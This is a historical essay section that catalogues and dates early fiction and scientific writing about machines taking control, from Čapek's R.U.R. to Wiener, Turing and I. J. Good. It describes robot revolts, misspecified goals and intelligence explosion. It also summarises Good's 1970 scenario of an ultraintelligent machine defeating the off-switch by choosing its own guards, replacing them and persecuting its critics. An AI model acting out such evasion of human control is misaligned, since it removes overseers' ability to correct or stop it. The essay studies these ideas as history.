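The magazine *10 Story Book* reprinted the story in September 1927 and March 1938, according to the blog post *The Truth Which Was at the Heart of It All Is So* (2025). Anyone who dated the story by the 1927 reprint would wrongly place it after Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926). According to the same post, the editor of *All-Story* billed it as "a 'different' story" because science fiction did not yet have a name. A search for "science fiction" would therefore miss it.

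In the opening of *The Mind Machine (1)*, Williams pretends that the text is a document from a government commission on the history of the Great War. Rosenberg used a similar device for his golem book, but Williams was unlikely to fool any reader of a fiction weekly. The frame treats the war as over, which is weak evidence that Williams wrote the story after the armistice of November 1918, since a writer could easily have imagined the peace a few months early.

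### *R.U.R.*

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Capek 1923, the English version) begins in the office of a factory that sells artificial workers. The general manager, Domin, tells a visitor how it started. Old Rossum, a physiologist, discovered a substance that behaved like living matter although its chemistry was different. He spent ten years making an artificial man, who lived for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, thought this absurd. He decided that a worker doesn't need to play the piano or feel happy, so he left out everything of that sort and made the robot.

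The visitor, Helena, marries Domin, and the next act takes place ten years later. Workers in America have rioted against the robots, people have armed the robots against the rioters, and governments have bought robots as soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians. Helena assumes that a commander ordered the killings. If she is right, those deaths don't count as AI-driven catastrophe, because people chose the targets.

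Two other things do count. First, women have stopped having children. Dr. Gall, the head of research, says that robots have made people superfluous, though he can't explain how that affects fertility. Second, universities are petitioning for limits on robot production, but the shareholders refuse and governments want more soldiers.

Then the robots revolt. At Helena's request, Gall has secretly made a few hundred of them more human, mainly by making them more irritable. One of these, Radius, tells her he wants to be master over people. In their manifesto, the robots call man a parasite and order all robots to kill everyone, preserve the factories and railways, and go back to work. They outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. They spare only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands.

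While the robots surround the house, the characters disagree about the cause of the revolt. Gall blames his own experiment, which altered some of the robots. Busman, who keeps the accounts, replies that only one robot in a million was altered, and blames the number of robots instead. Alquist blames everyone who made robots for profit or for progress. Gall's and Busman's explanations are fairly compatible, since the altered robots lead the revolt and the ordinary ones make up its army.

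Domin never gets to try his plan for preventing another revolt. He wants a factory in every country, each making robots of a different colour and language, so that each factory's robots will hate all the others.

The robots win, then discover that they can't replace themselves. They last about twenty years, and Helena has burned the only copy of the formula for making them. Most of the factory's workers were robots, so they had been making more of their own kind, but only with instructions they did not possess. In the final scene, two of the altered robots fall in love, and Alquist, the last surviving human, sends them off as a new Adam and Eve. Čapek leaves some hope for whatever comes after humanity.

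### Robots made of living matter

In a newspaper column of 9 June 1935, translated as Čapek (1996), *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, Čapek complained that everyone now imagined his robots with metal limbs and cogwheels inside. He was reacting to news of a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world. He wrote that his own robots came from chemistry, and he refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people, or that rebellion could awaken in cogwheels.

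The play supports the column, which matters because authors can misremember what they meant, as Butler did. Old Rossum's discovery is a "colloidal mess" in a test tube, and the factory makes bodies rather than engines.

Even so, *R.U.R.* passes the four tests. A company makes the robots, they decide for themselves to revolt, and they kill nearly every human being. What they are made of matters only for the optional machine test, which the play fails by Čapek's own account. Domin compares making robots to making petrol engines, but he is talking about keeping the design simple and cheap, so the comparison is weak evidence that the robots are machines. "The Mind Machine" passes this stricter test, although its revolt is far less famous than the one in *R.U.R.*

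### Why timelines disagree about *R.U.R.*

The play has one date of publication in Czech and several dates of delivery:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The Prague publisher Aventinum prints the Czech text | November 1920 |
| Amateurs perform the play in Hradec Králové | 2 January 1921 |
| The National Theatre in Prague performs it | 25 January 1921 |
| First performance abroad, in Aachen | 1921 |
| First performance in New York | 1922 |
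| First performance in London | 1923 |
| English versions in print | 1923 |

Most of the performance dates come from the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Czech word ROBOT celebrates its 100th anniversary this year* (2021). Čapek had expected the National Theatre to stage the play before the end of 1920, so he had it printed in time. The theatre postponed it, but an amateur company in Hradec Králové, directed by a railway inspector, went ahead despite the postponement and performed it first.

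The gap between printing and first performance was therefore between 33 and 62 days, depending on which day in November the book was printed. Because the gap includes New Year's Day, *Timeline of AI safety* and *AI Risk & Opportunity* list the play a year apart. The centenary was also dated in two ways. A Czech article, *Čapkova hra o Robotech* (2020), counted a hundred years from the book, while the ministry counted from the National Theatre production.

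Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* has two possible first-performance dates in 1921. *Sté výročí Čapkových robotů*, a report by the Czech news agency ČTK, dates the Klicpera amateur society's performance to 2 January and calls the Prague performance on 25 January the official premiere.

The ministry's English text also says that Čapek began writing "in the early 1920s". Since the play was in print by November 1920, the phrase must mean early in 1920.

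The English translations of the play also differ from the Czech text and from each other. Blackbird's *Variant Editions of R.U.R. in Translation* (2022) found three different English versions, all with a copyright date of 1923. The two American versions omit Alquist's long closing speech from the Czech play. Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, adds that Paul Selver's translation removed Damon, a robot whom Kinyon considers central to the play's philosophy. Čapek also revised the Czech text for a 1921 edition.

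An English sentence from *R.U.R.* is therefore good evidence for 1923, but using it as evidence for 1920 requires finding its counterpart in the first Czech edition. The cuts also affect the play's apparent stance, because a reader who has only the shortened ending may think the play is gloomier than Čapek intended.

### Was "Automata" the first of its kind?

Taylor and Dorin describe how American pulp magazines, cheap fiction magazines that spread in the 1920s, began publishing stories about self-reproducing robots and evolving machines. They suggest that the first may have been "Automata", by the British writer S. Fowler Wright, which *Weird Tales* printed in September 1929.

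"Automata" has three episodes. In the first, a scientist called Dr. Tilwin tells the British Association that machines will soon take over what people do. In the second, machines are everywhere and children have become rare. In the third, the last man alive is making a drawing, one of the few jobs that still need imagination. He is sentenced to death because he doesn't finish it properly.

Wright's machines win mainly because people prefer them. Industrial workers disappear because they cost too much, and servants because they go out of fashion. When some cities rebel, the machines defeat them with the help of human allies. By the end the machines design their own successors and no longer need people, though it isn't clear that they want anything. The last man can see no purpose in a world of machines, and he thinks of consciousness as a brief skin disease on an otherwise unconscious universe.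 Eliot's narrator had imagined a similar world without consciousness fifty years earlier.

None of the machines in "The Mind Machine" makes another, so the story doesn't disprove Taylor and Dorin's suggestion. Evans builds the mind machine, and the trains and dynamos it commands came from ordinary factories. The story is one of two earlier ones that might seem to disprove the suggestion, because it appeared in an American magazine more than ten years before "Automata" and its catastrophe is just as wide.

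Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants", which *Weird Tales* printed in 1926, comes closer. A scientist named Detmold builds a metal brain and applies electrical vibrations to it until it shows faint signs of consciousness. The brain, which runs on atomic power, then builds an army of robots 300 feet tall that go on a rampage. The story predates Wright's magazine story of machine disaster by three years. But the brain builds only soldiers, so it doesn't reproduce itself, and neither did the Manchester machines in *Coningsby*.

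So the suggestion holds only if self-reproduction is required. If any AI-driven catastrophe counts, "The Mind Machine" is the earliest of the three. Limiting the comparison to science-fiction magazines, which Taylor and Dorin were writing about, doesn't clearly put "Automata" first. *All-Story*, which published "The Mind Machine", was a general fiction magazine, but *Weird Tales*, which published "Automata", wasn't strictly a science-fiction magazine either.

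The words "American" and "magazine" also matter. Guy Dent's *Emperor of the If* (1926), a British novel, includes a future in which self-reproducing machines dominate humanity. Dent explains this future with a joke about wars to end wars. Men invented machines to fight in because they couldn't face poison gas. A war to abolish poison gas then used so much of it that civilians had to live inside machines too. After that came another war to end the war, in which the machines first showed signs of revolt. The novel predates Wright's story by three years, and Grove's book about locomotives predates both, but neither Dent's book nor Grove's appeared in an American magazine.

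### Cover dates and serials

The year is enough to put the works from 1919, 1926 and 1929 in order, but for stories published closer together the exact date can matter. American monthlies generally reached newsstands some weeks before the month on the cover, because a later date made an issue look current for longer. A January 1930 issue might well have been on sale in December 1929, in which case a timeline that lists only the cover year would be off by a year.

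It is safest to record the cover date and treat the publication date as a range that begins a month or two earlier. An announcement in the previous issue, a newspaper advertisement or a copyright registration may narrow that range. Editors sometimes kept manuscripts for months, so the story may have been written much earlier.

Each instalment of a serial has its own date. Laurence Manning's *The Man Who Awoke* ran in five parts in *Wonder Stories* during 1933 and wasn't published as a single book until 1975. The hero sleeps for 5,000 years at a time. Around the year 10,000 he finds a world supervised by the Brain, a giant computer that makes human life easy from birth to death. Manning raises the question of what the Brain will do when it realises that people are superfluous. The description of the Brain dates from the instalment that contains it, so using the book's date would place it 42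 years too late.

Numbered parts don't always mean a serial, though. Wright's story is listed as "Automata: I–III", but all three episodes appeared in the September 1929 issue.

### Campbell under two names

John W. Campbell, who became one of the most influential editors in science fiction, wrote two very different stories about machines that improve themselves.

In "The Last Evolution" (1932), people and intelligent machines live together as partners until invaders from another solar system attack the Earth. To stop them, the machines design a more intelligent machine, which designs a better one, and so on. The last in the series, a being of pure force, drives the invaders off, but by then humanity is dead. The last two people had consoled themselves that the machines were their children and would go on evolving, far faster than biological life could.

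The story comes very close to describing an intelligence explosion, but it isn't an AI-driven catastrophe, because the invaders kill everyone. The machines fight on humanity's side and fail to save it. One speech calls life a parasite that nature has now removed, which is easy to quote as if the machines had killed everyone.

Lionel Britton's play *Brain* (1930) fails to qualify for a similar reason. Its characters build an enormous mechanical brain to run human affairs on utopian lines. They come to treat it as a god and to regard thinking against it as a sign of mental illness. The machine takes over, possibly harmfully, but a wandering star, not the machine, destroys the planet.

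In Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), a human-like race on another planet builds a thinking machine and gives it the job of making better versions of itself. The improved machine supplies everything the people in its care need, so they grow stupid and uncivilised, forget how to look after themselves, and worship it. Because it wants what is good for them, the machine decides to leave so that they can recover. This roughly reverses Forster's plot, in which people die because the Machine fails. The story passes the scale and maker tests if a human-like race counts as people, and it would be odd to exclude them.

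Campbell signed "The Machine" as Don A. Stuart, so a search for Campbell's name in the magazines of 1935 could miss it, just as a search for "Han Ryner" could miss a story signed Henri Ner. The larger risk is that someone using bylines to count the 1930s writers who imagined self-improving machines would count Campbell and Stuart as two people.

### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" is the clearest case so far of a wrongly specified goal. Its robots, the humanoids, follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They apply the last part more strictly than anyone intended, stopping people from doing nearly everything they enjoy because it carries some risk of injury. People who are unhappy about this are given a brain treatment that makes them happy. No one can escape, because the humanoids are carrying the same service from planet to planet.

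The humanoids want exactly what their maker told them to want. They have no resentment or ambition for themselves, and no one dies in a revolt. The catastrophe is that people lose every choice that matters, including the choice to be discontented. The surgery makes it much harder to argue that these people are unharmed than it is with Butler's well-kept human pets.

Williamson later said he wrote it in the shadow of the Second World War and the atomic bomb, because he worried that inventions made "with the best intentions" might have disastrous consequences. His account makes the story's stance easy to record as a warning.

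*Astounding Science Fiction* printed the story in July 1947. Williamson's sequel ran in the same magazine from March to May 1948 as "...And Searching Mind", and appeared as a book, *The Humanoids*, in 1949. The book did not include the original story until a 1980 edition. A reader who first found the Prime Directive in that edition could wrongly date it to 1980, 1949 or 1948 instead of 1947.

### Weapons that go on without people

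Joseph E. Kelleam's "Rust" (1939) takes place after humanity has been wiped out. A few human-designed robots remain and try to build more before they corrode. They fail, so they end up much like Čapek's robots after Helena burns the formula.

Philip K. Dick removed that obstacle in "Second Variety" (1953). The West is losing a years-long war with the East and builds small killer robots that can repair themselves and manufacture more. Each generation is more sophisticated, and eventually the robots become too dangerous for their designers to approach, so people leave them to run their own underground production. The robots begin to design new types, including some that look human and can get inside the soldiers' bunkers. One character wonders whether they are the start of a new species that will succeed man.

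People gave the robots one purpose, to kill, and the robots keep killing after they stop distinguishing between the two sides. This makes the cause test harder to apply than in any of the other stories. People decided to fight the war that ruined the Earth, so the deaths it caused don't count. The later killings do count, because by then no human is choosing the targets or can call the robots off.

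## Lectures, reports and scientific papers, 1948 to 1970

By 1953, when Dick's story about killer robots appeared, mathematicians had spent several years discussing machines that could reproduce themselves or outthink people. They often presented these ideas in lectures, broadcasts and private reports before publishing them, so a single text can reasonably be dated to three or four different years. One essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener went unpublished for more than sixty years.

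Newspapers around the world also reported an October 1946 speech by Viscount Mountbatten, the British naval commander, about an "electronic brain" that might show choice and judgement. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes the reaction in *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a post on Oxford University Press's blog. Journalists warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and one article suggested that humans might become extinct. An article like that would pass all four tests. Proudfoot dates the coverage to the late 1940s and early 1950s, so some of it may be older than anything the mathematicians said. A search of newspapers from October 1946 onwards could settle that.

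### Von Neumann's automata

In September 1948 John von Neumann gave a lecture in Pasadena, California, called "The General and Logical Theory of Automata". He started from the common observation that machines make things simpler than themselves. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete plan of it and the equipment to carry out the plan, so it should always be the more complicated of the two.

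Von Neumann's solution to this uses a machine with three parts and a tape. The first part can build any machine the tape describes, and the second can copy the tape. The third controls the other two, puts a copy of the tape into the new machine, and releases it. If the tape describes these three parts, the machine builds a copy of itself, which can do the same. If the tape also describes an extra component, the offspring will include it. A random change to that part of the tape would pass to later generations, much like a mutation.

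He concluded that automata below a certain threshold of complication can make only simpler automata, while those above it can reproduce or even "construct higher entities". He went further in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* also quotes. He said that above a "critical size" the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself.

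Neither lecture describes any harm, so both fail the scale and cause tests. Neither describes a loss of control either. Both anticipate the intelligence explosion, because they describe machines that build better machines. The word "explosive" arguably also implies that this process accelerates.

The 1948 lecture was published in 1951 and reprinted in James R. Newman's anthology *The World of Mathematics* (1956). Alan Turing's mother, Sara, quoted it from that anthology in "Computing Machinery", a chapter of her memoir of her son, so someone relying on later quotations could misdate the lecture to 1956. The Illinois lectures were published only in 1966, nine years after von Neumann's death, edited by Arthur Burks. Comparing Burks's text with any surviving transcript would help to test an argument that depends on the single word "explosive".

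Because of that delay, I. J. Good's 1959 account of an "explosion" of machine design appeared in print before von Neumann's, although von Neumann delivered his first.

### Turing's two talks

In a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing considered building a robot with television cameras, microphones and wheels, and letting it roam the countryside to learn for itself. He joked that "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". Proudfoot (2017) quotes the passage at length in *Child machines*. A single robot isn't a danger to society, so the passage fails the scale test. The report also didn't reach the public until 1968, when it first appeared in a book, according to *A full listing of Turing's papers*, a bibliography on the website of his biographer Andrew Hodges.

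Turing said much more in two talks a few years later. In the radio talk "Can Digital Computers Think?" he argued that it is not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains. He then asked where we would be if a machine thought more intelligently than we do. Even if we could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He said that pigs or rats might also supersede us one day, but that we have lived with them for so long that we no longer worry about it. He thought the new danger was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

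The other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", is mostly about how a machine could learn from experience. Near the end, Turing assumed, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. He said intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand the machines. The machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

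Both talks describe at least the prospect of a machine takeover. As with Butler's letter, whether they describe a catastrophe depends on whether losing supremacy counts as a harm. The case is stronger for the radio talk, because Turing calls the prospect a "danger and humiliation". The machines in both talks improve through learning and conversation rather than by designing better machines, so Turing anticipates the intelligence explosion but does not state it in full.

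### When Turing spoke, and why people cite 1996

*Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) dates the first broadcast of Turing's radio talk to 15 May 1951, with a repeat on 3 July. The BBC recorded the talk on disc beforehand and typed a transcript from the recording. The disc is lost, but the transcript and Turing's own script survive. The talk aired on the Third Programme, an intellectual station whose typical broadcast had an estimated 90,000 listeners in 1949. Its audience was therefore probably far larger than the few friends to whom Marshall read "Ye Machine".

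Sara Turing heard a recording of it at her son's house, but he refused to listen with her. Writing a few years later in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, another chapter of the memoir, she calls it the second talk in the series. It was actually the third, and she miscounted because she left out the opening speaker, Douglas Hartree.

"A Heretical Theory" is harder to date. The catalogue entry at King's College, Cambridge, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, describes it as a lecture to the "'51 Society" at Manchester and dates it "c. 1951". According to Jack Copeland's introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, The '51 Society was a BBC discussion programme that was named after the year it first aired and ran for several years. Turing died in June 1954, so he must have given the talk between 1951 and June 1954, most likely in 1951. BBC programme listings might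 give the exact day. Until someone finds it, the ordering rule can't be used to determine which of the two talks came first.

The heretical talk was nevertheless in print by 1959. Hodges's bibliography records that Sara Turing included it in her memoir, *Alan M. Turing*, and the book's front matter shows that W. Heffer & Sons published the first edition that year. References often give 1996, when the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed the talk, because a journal article is easier to find and cite than a text at the back of a biography. That date is 37 years after the first publication and at least 41 years after the talk.

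The earliest printing of the radio talk listed in Hodges's bibliography is from 1999. A timeline based on publication dates would put Turing's two talks forty years apart, though he may have given them within months of each other.

### Was Turing mocking the fear?

Proudfoot thinks Turing was making fun of people who feared intelligent machines. She notes that he also made fun of the optimists, as when he told a newspaper that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. She takes his mention of pigs and rats as mockery, and his reference to Butler's satirical novel as a sign that he was being ironic. She also points out that he called the prospect "remote", and that in 1952 he thought it would be at least a hundred years before a computer passed his test for thinking.

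Some of Turing's wording supports her. He clearly enjoyed the thought of intellectuals struggling to keep up with the machines, and he introduced the takeover with "for the sake of argument".

But Proudfoot's quotation joins the two talks. In her version, Turing signals irony by citing *Erewhon* and then adds the remark about the pig and the rat. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, prints the two passages separately and in full, showing that the reference to *Erewhon* comes from one broadcast and the remark about the animals from the other. The joke about *Erewhon* can therefore hardly be a signal that the remark about the animals is ironic.

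Her quotation of "remote" is also too short, because the whole phrase is "remote but not astronomically remote", and Turing goes on to say that the danger "is certainly something which can give us anxiety". He contrasts machines, which might overtake us much sooner, with the pig and the rat, whose intelligence has hardly changed in all the time we have known them. He would have had no reason to say that the new danger is closer if he had meant that fearing machines is as silly as fearing pigs. Shortly afterwards he said that speakers on this subject usually offer some comfort by naming a human quality that no machine could ever imitate, but that he could offer no such comfort.

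Jones found only one review, by Martin Armstrong in *The Listener*. Armstrong disliked the idea of thinking machines because he thought it misused the word "think", and he said that it didn't frighten him. His review doesn't suggest that listeners heard a joke.

Gonçalves proposes that the talks were satire aimed at intellectuals who guarded their own authority, but that Turing really did believe machines would overtake them. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) similarly describes Turing's replies to his critics as irony "not without a point". Proudfoot herself comes close to this view in *Child machines*, where she writes that Turing's tongue-in-cheek remarks about educating a machine sit alongside his "very serious intent" to set out a research programme.

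The radio talk is therefore best listed as a mild warning, with no call to action. The heretical talk is a thought experiment with jokes. Proudfoot also wrote in 2018 that progress since 1952 gave no reason to doubt Turing's long timescale. AI has since advanced far faster than she expected, but that doesn't change what Turing meant in 1951.

### Wiener and the governing machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His book *Cybernetics* came out in 1948. In a passage reprinted online as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he calls the fast computer "an ideal central nervous system to an apparatus for automatic control". It could take in information from photoelectric cells and thermometers and drive motors in response, so it could run a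 factory. Wiener expected such machines to do to routine brainwork what earlier machines had done to manual labour.

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed the book in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect data on how people were likely to behave and treat politics as a game in which the state was always the best-informed player. Dubarle feared a world state that kept the masses statistically happy through deliberate injustice, and he wrote that Hobbes's Leviathan would be a pleasant joke by comparison.

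Most English-speaking readers know Dubarle's article from the long extract in Wiener's next book, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Wiener was less afraid of the machine itself, which he thought was far too crude to seize power. He thought the real danger was a small group of people using it to control everyone else. In Wiener's version, the harm fails the cause test because people do it. Dubarle's version is harder to judge because his machine does much of the governing, so the fairest entry for it is "disputed".

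### An essay that waited until 2013

In 1949 *The New York Times* asked Wiener for an article about the coming machine age. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the editor rejected the first draft, which is now lost, and asked for another. io9's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* adds that the newspaper then wanted another rewrite and did not print the essay at the time. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar researching Karl Popper, found a version in MIT's archives in December 2012. The *Times* published a long extract in May 2013, alongside Markoff (2013), *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots*.

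In *The Machine Age*, Wiener warned that the new machines could make a routine factory worker "not worth hiring at any price". If industry went on valuing people as it did then, he expected "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". The harm would affect a whole society. The cause test is disputed here too, because the warning raises the same question the Luddites did about whether machines or employers cause the harm.

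In the draft, Wiener also warned about machines that do what people ask and not what they want, an idea that became much more important later. He illustrated it by retelling "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's 1902 horror story about a talisman that grants wishes. In the story, a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

Wiener used the monkey's paw again in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, so the discovery of the draft moves his first known use back by only about a year. The draft can have had little influence, because hardly anyone apart from the editor can have read it before 2012. The surviving typescript is marked version 3. The first draft is lost, so nobody can tell whether it included the monkey's paw.

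### "The purpose which we really desire"

Wiener gave the best-known version of the idea in a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science meeting in Chicago in late December 1959. *Science* published the talk on 6 May 1960 as "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation".

Wiener began by rejecting the view that a machine can never do more than its designers understand. His main example was a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which learned from experience and could beat Samuel after some hours of practice. Wiener claimed only that understanding such a program might take too long, not that it was impossible. Similarly, a driver who knows exactly how a car works may still hit a wall before the brakes take effect.

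Suppose a country trains a machine on war games and scores it on victories. If the scoring leaves out something the country cares about, the machine may find a plan that counts as a victory but destroys the country, even if it doesn't malfunction or hate anyone. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

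This passes all four tests, and Wiener clearly meant it as a warning. Williamson had already written a story about a wrongly specified goal in 1947, and Lucian wrote one in the second century about a pestle that fetches too much water. Wiener's contribution was to state the problem in general terms and explain when it becomes dangerous. He worried about bad instructions given to machines too fast to stop, because a bad instruction does limited damage if somebody can correct it in time.

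### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960 with a short article that added "A Refutation" to the same title. He insisted that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will of its own. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, only what has been put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from those by rules the programmer supplied. Even a program that modifies itself does so by such rules.

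Samuel wrote the checkers program, so he was in a good position to know, and his reply is hard to fault as a description of the machines of 1960. It also fairly corrects any reader who took Wiener's talk of genies literally. But it misses Wiener's main argument, which doesn't require a machine with a will. The war machine does exactly what its programmers told it to do, and their instructions cause the disaster. If everything that comes out of a machine is something people put in, it matters more that they put in the right thing.

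Turing and his colleagues had a similar argument on the radio nine years earlier. They discussed Ada Lovelace's remark, made in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Jones shows that Hartree accepted this and that the mathematician Max Newman had reservations, because programmers can't always predict what their own programs will do. Turing rejected it because, although he agreed that a working machine does only what we order, he saw no reason to suppose that when we give the orders "we know what we are doing". Samuel's reply establishes that a machine does only what we order, which Turing accepted, but doesn't address whether we know what we are doing when we give the orders.

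### Good's explosion

I. J. Good was a code-breaker with Turing during the war. His 1959 report for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, is mostly about neurons and the perceptron, an early learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt modelled loosely on the brain. The passage people quote is on the last page of the text.

Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He wrote that "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer need to work. The result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

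He also expected the change to be sudden. He thought that an artificial brain would probably not be very useful until it was close to a critical size, and that there would soon be a great many excellent ones after that. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would produce useful results earlier and give people longer to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989.

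The report contains all four parts of the intelligence explosion. It meets the loss-of-control part because the outcome it describes depends on the machines. It also passes the four tests and is the earliest of these scientists' texts to mention human extermination as a possible result.

Good's paper is usually dated 1959 because its cover gives the date 2 June 1959. According to a footnote, he based it on a lecture he gave at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. He may have described the intelligence explosion in that lecture, about half a year earlier, but the footnote doesn't prove it, because speakers often add a speculative ending when they write up a talk. The safe entry is June 1959, with December 1958 noted as possible.

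This reference report also needs a date of circulation, which falls between delivery and publication and marks when copies first reached readers without going on general sale. IBM printed the text as a numbered research report, and such reports went to a limited readership, so 1959 is best described as its date of circulation.

Good returned to the subject in "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", a short piece in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), an anthology he edited of what he called partly-baked ideas. The public could buy the book, so anyone looking for the first open publication of Good's argument should check that piece before citing his more famous paper.

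### The ultraintelligent machine

In that paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people ever need to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it.

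People often quote Good's remark about the last invention without its proviso, which makes him sound more cheerful than he was. He was still hopeful. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he only briefly mentioned the possibility that the human race would become redundant.

His first step follows from the definition. The explosion needs a further assumption, that each machine can go on making large improvements. Suppose that the first redesign makes a machine 50% better, the next 25%, the next 12.5%, and so on. The machines would improve forever but never reach two and a half times the ability of the original. Good gave no argument to rule out this pattern. He did argue that the step from ordinary to superhuman intelligence would be cheap. He thought it fairly probable that, if somebody could build a machine as clever as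 a person, one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent.

Good also estimated the machine's value, using the economist John Maynard Keynes as his unit. Someone had put Keynes's worth to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, though he admitted that "the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a keynes, £100 million, on building it. An online copy of the paper gives the chance of success that would justify this spending as "about 108", followed by a typist's note to check the superscript. A probability can't be 108, but 10⁻⁸ fits the passage, because one chance in a hundred million of gaining £100,000 trillion is worth £1 billion, ten times the cost.

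### Why Good's paper has three years

According to Good's own note, he based the paper on talks in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineering meeting in January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963, and amended it slightly in May 1964. Hackaday's date of 1964 is therefore the year of the final version. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the writing to 1965, which is a year too late.

*Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. Many people date that volume to 1965, but the publisher's online record and an online bibliography's entry for the paper both have 1966. Most likely, the volume carried a 1965 copyright date and reached readers around the turn of the year, as may have happened with Grove's second novel. The copyright page together with a library's date stamp or an early review would settle the question. Until then,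 the range for publication is 1965–1966.

The idea is older than any of these years, since it was in the IBM report by June 1959. Good acknowledges this when he introduces the phrase "intelligence explosion", where he refers readers to three earlier works.

### Switching off the power

Good was more worried in "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers" (1970). Some people had suggested controlling an ultraintelligent machine by standing ready to cut its power. In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, Good explained how this might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later imprisoned or executed if necessary. He concluded that people should pay attention to the machine's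 motivation, as they should to that of politicians.

The plan is weakest at the start, because it works only if people take the machine's advice about who should guard it. But people would presumably have built the machine for its advice, and each recommendation looks harmless on its own. In 1951 Turing had assumed that turning off the power might work, though people would still feel humbled. Good gave a reason to doubt that turning off the power would work.

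Good also considered a world in which machines that were not conscious had replaced people. Their society would carry on in a complicated way with nobody there to take an interest, much like George Eliot's silent planet. He gave such a world a value of zero. He thought many human societies had been worse, since most of their members lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

Good proposed an association to study the subject, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards by 1980.

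### How to cite a text with several years

| Text | Delivered or circulated | First published | Passes all four tests? | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, Pasadena lecture | September 1948 | 1951 | no (no harm) | thought experiment |
| Dubarle, review of *Cybernetics* | – | 28 December 1948 | disputed (cause) | warning |
| Wiener, "The Machine Age" | written 1949, not circulated | 2013 | disputed (cause) | warning |
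| Von Neumann, Illinois lectures | December 1949 | 1966 | no (no harm) | thought experiment |
| Turing, "Can Digital Computers Think?" | 15 May 1951 | 1999 | yes, if losing supremacy is a harm | warning |
| Turing, "A Heretical Theory" | 1951–1954, probably 1951 | 1959 | yes, if losing supremacy is a harm | thought experiment |
| Good, IBM report | 2 June 1959, perhaps 17 December 1958 | not established | yes | hope and warning |
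| Wiener, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences" | December 1959 | 6 May 1960 | yes | warning |
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | October 1962 to January 1963 | 1965 or 1966 | yes, if redundancy is a harm | hope |
| Good, "Some Future Social Repercussions" | – | 1970 | yes | warning |

A citation of such a text should give the year that the claim depends on and what happened in that year, then the year of first publication, and finally the edition quoted. Turing's lecture would be cited as "broadcast about 1951, first published 1959, quoted from the 2004 edition", which helps prevent readers from mistaking it for a work of 1996.

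The date a text circulated is not good evidence that a later author could have read it unless that author is known to have had a copy.

Wording from a printed version can be dated to the earlier talk only if it also appears in a script, transcript or recording. Turing's remark about the pig and the rat can be dated to his talk because it appears in his surviving script. Good's "explosion" has not yet been confirmed in a record of the December 1958 talk, so it is given the date on the IBM report.

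## Novels, reported remarks, email lists and web pages, 1966 to 2003

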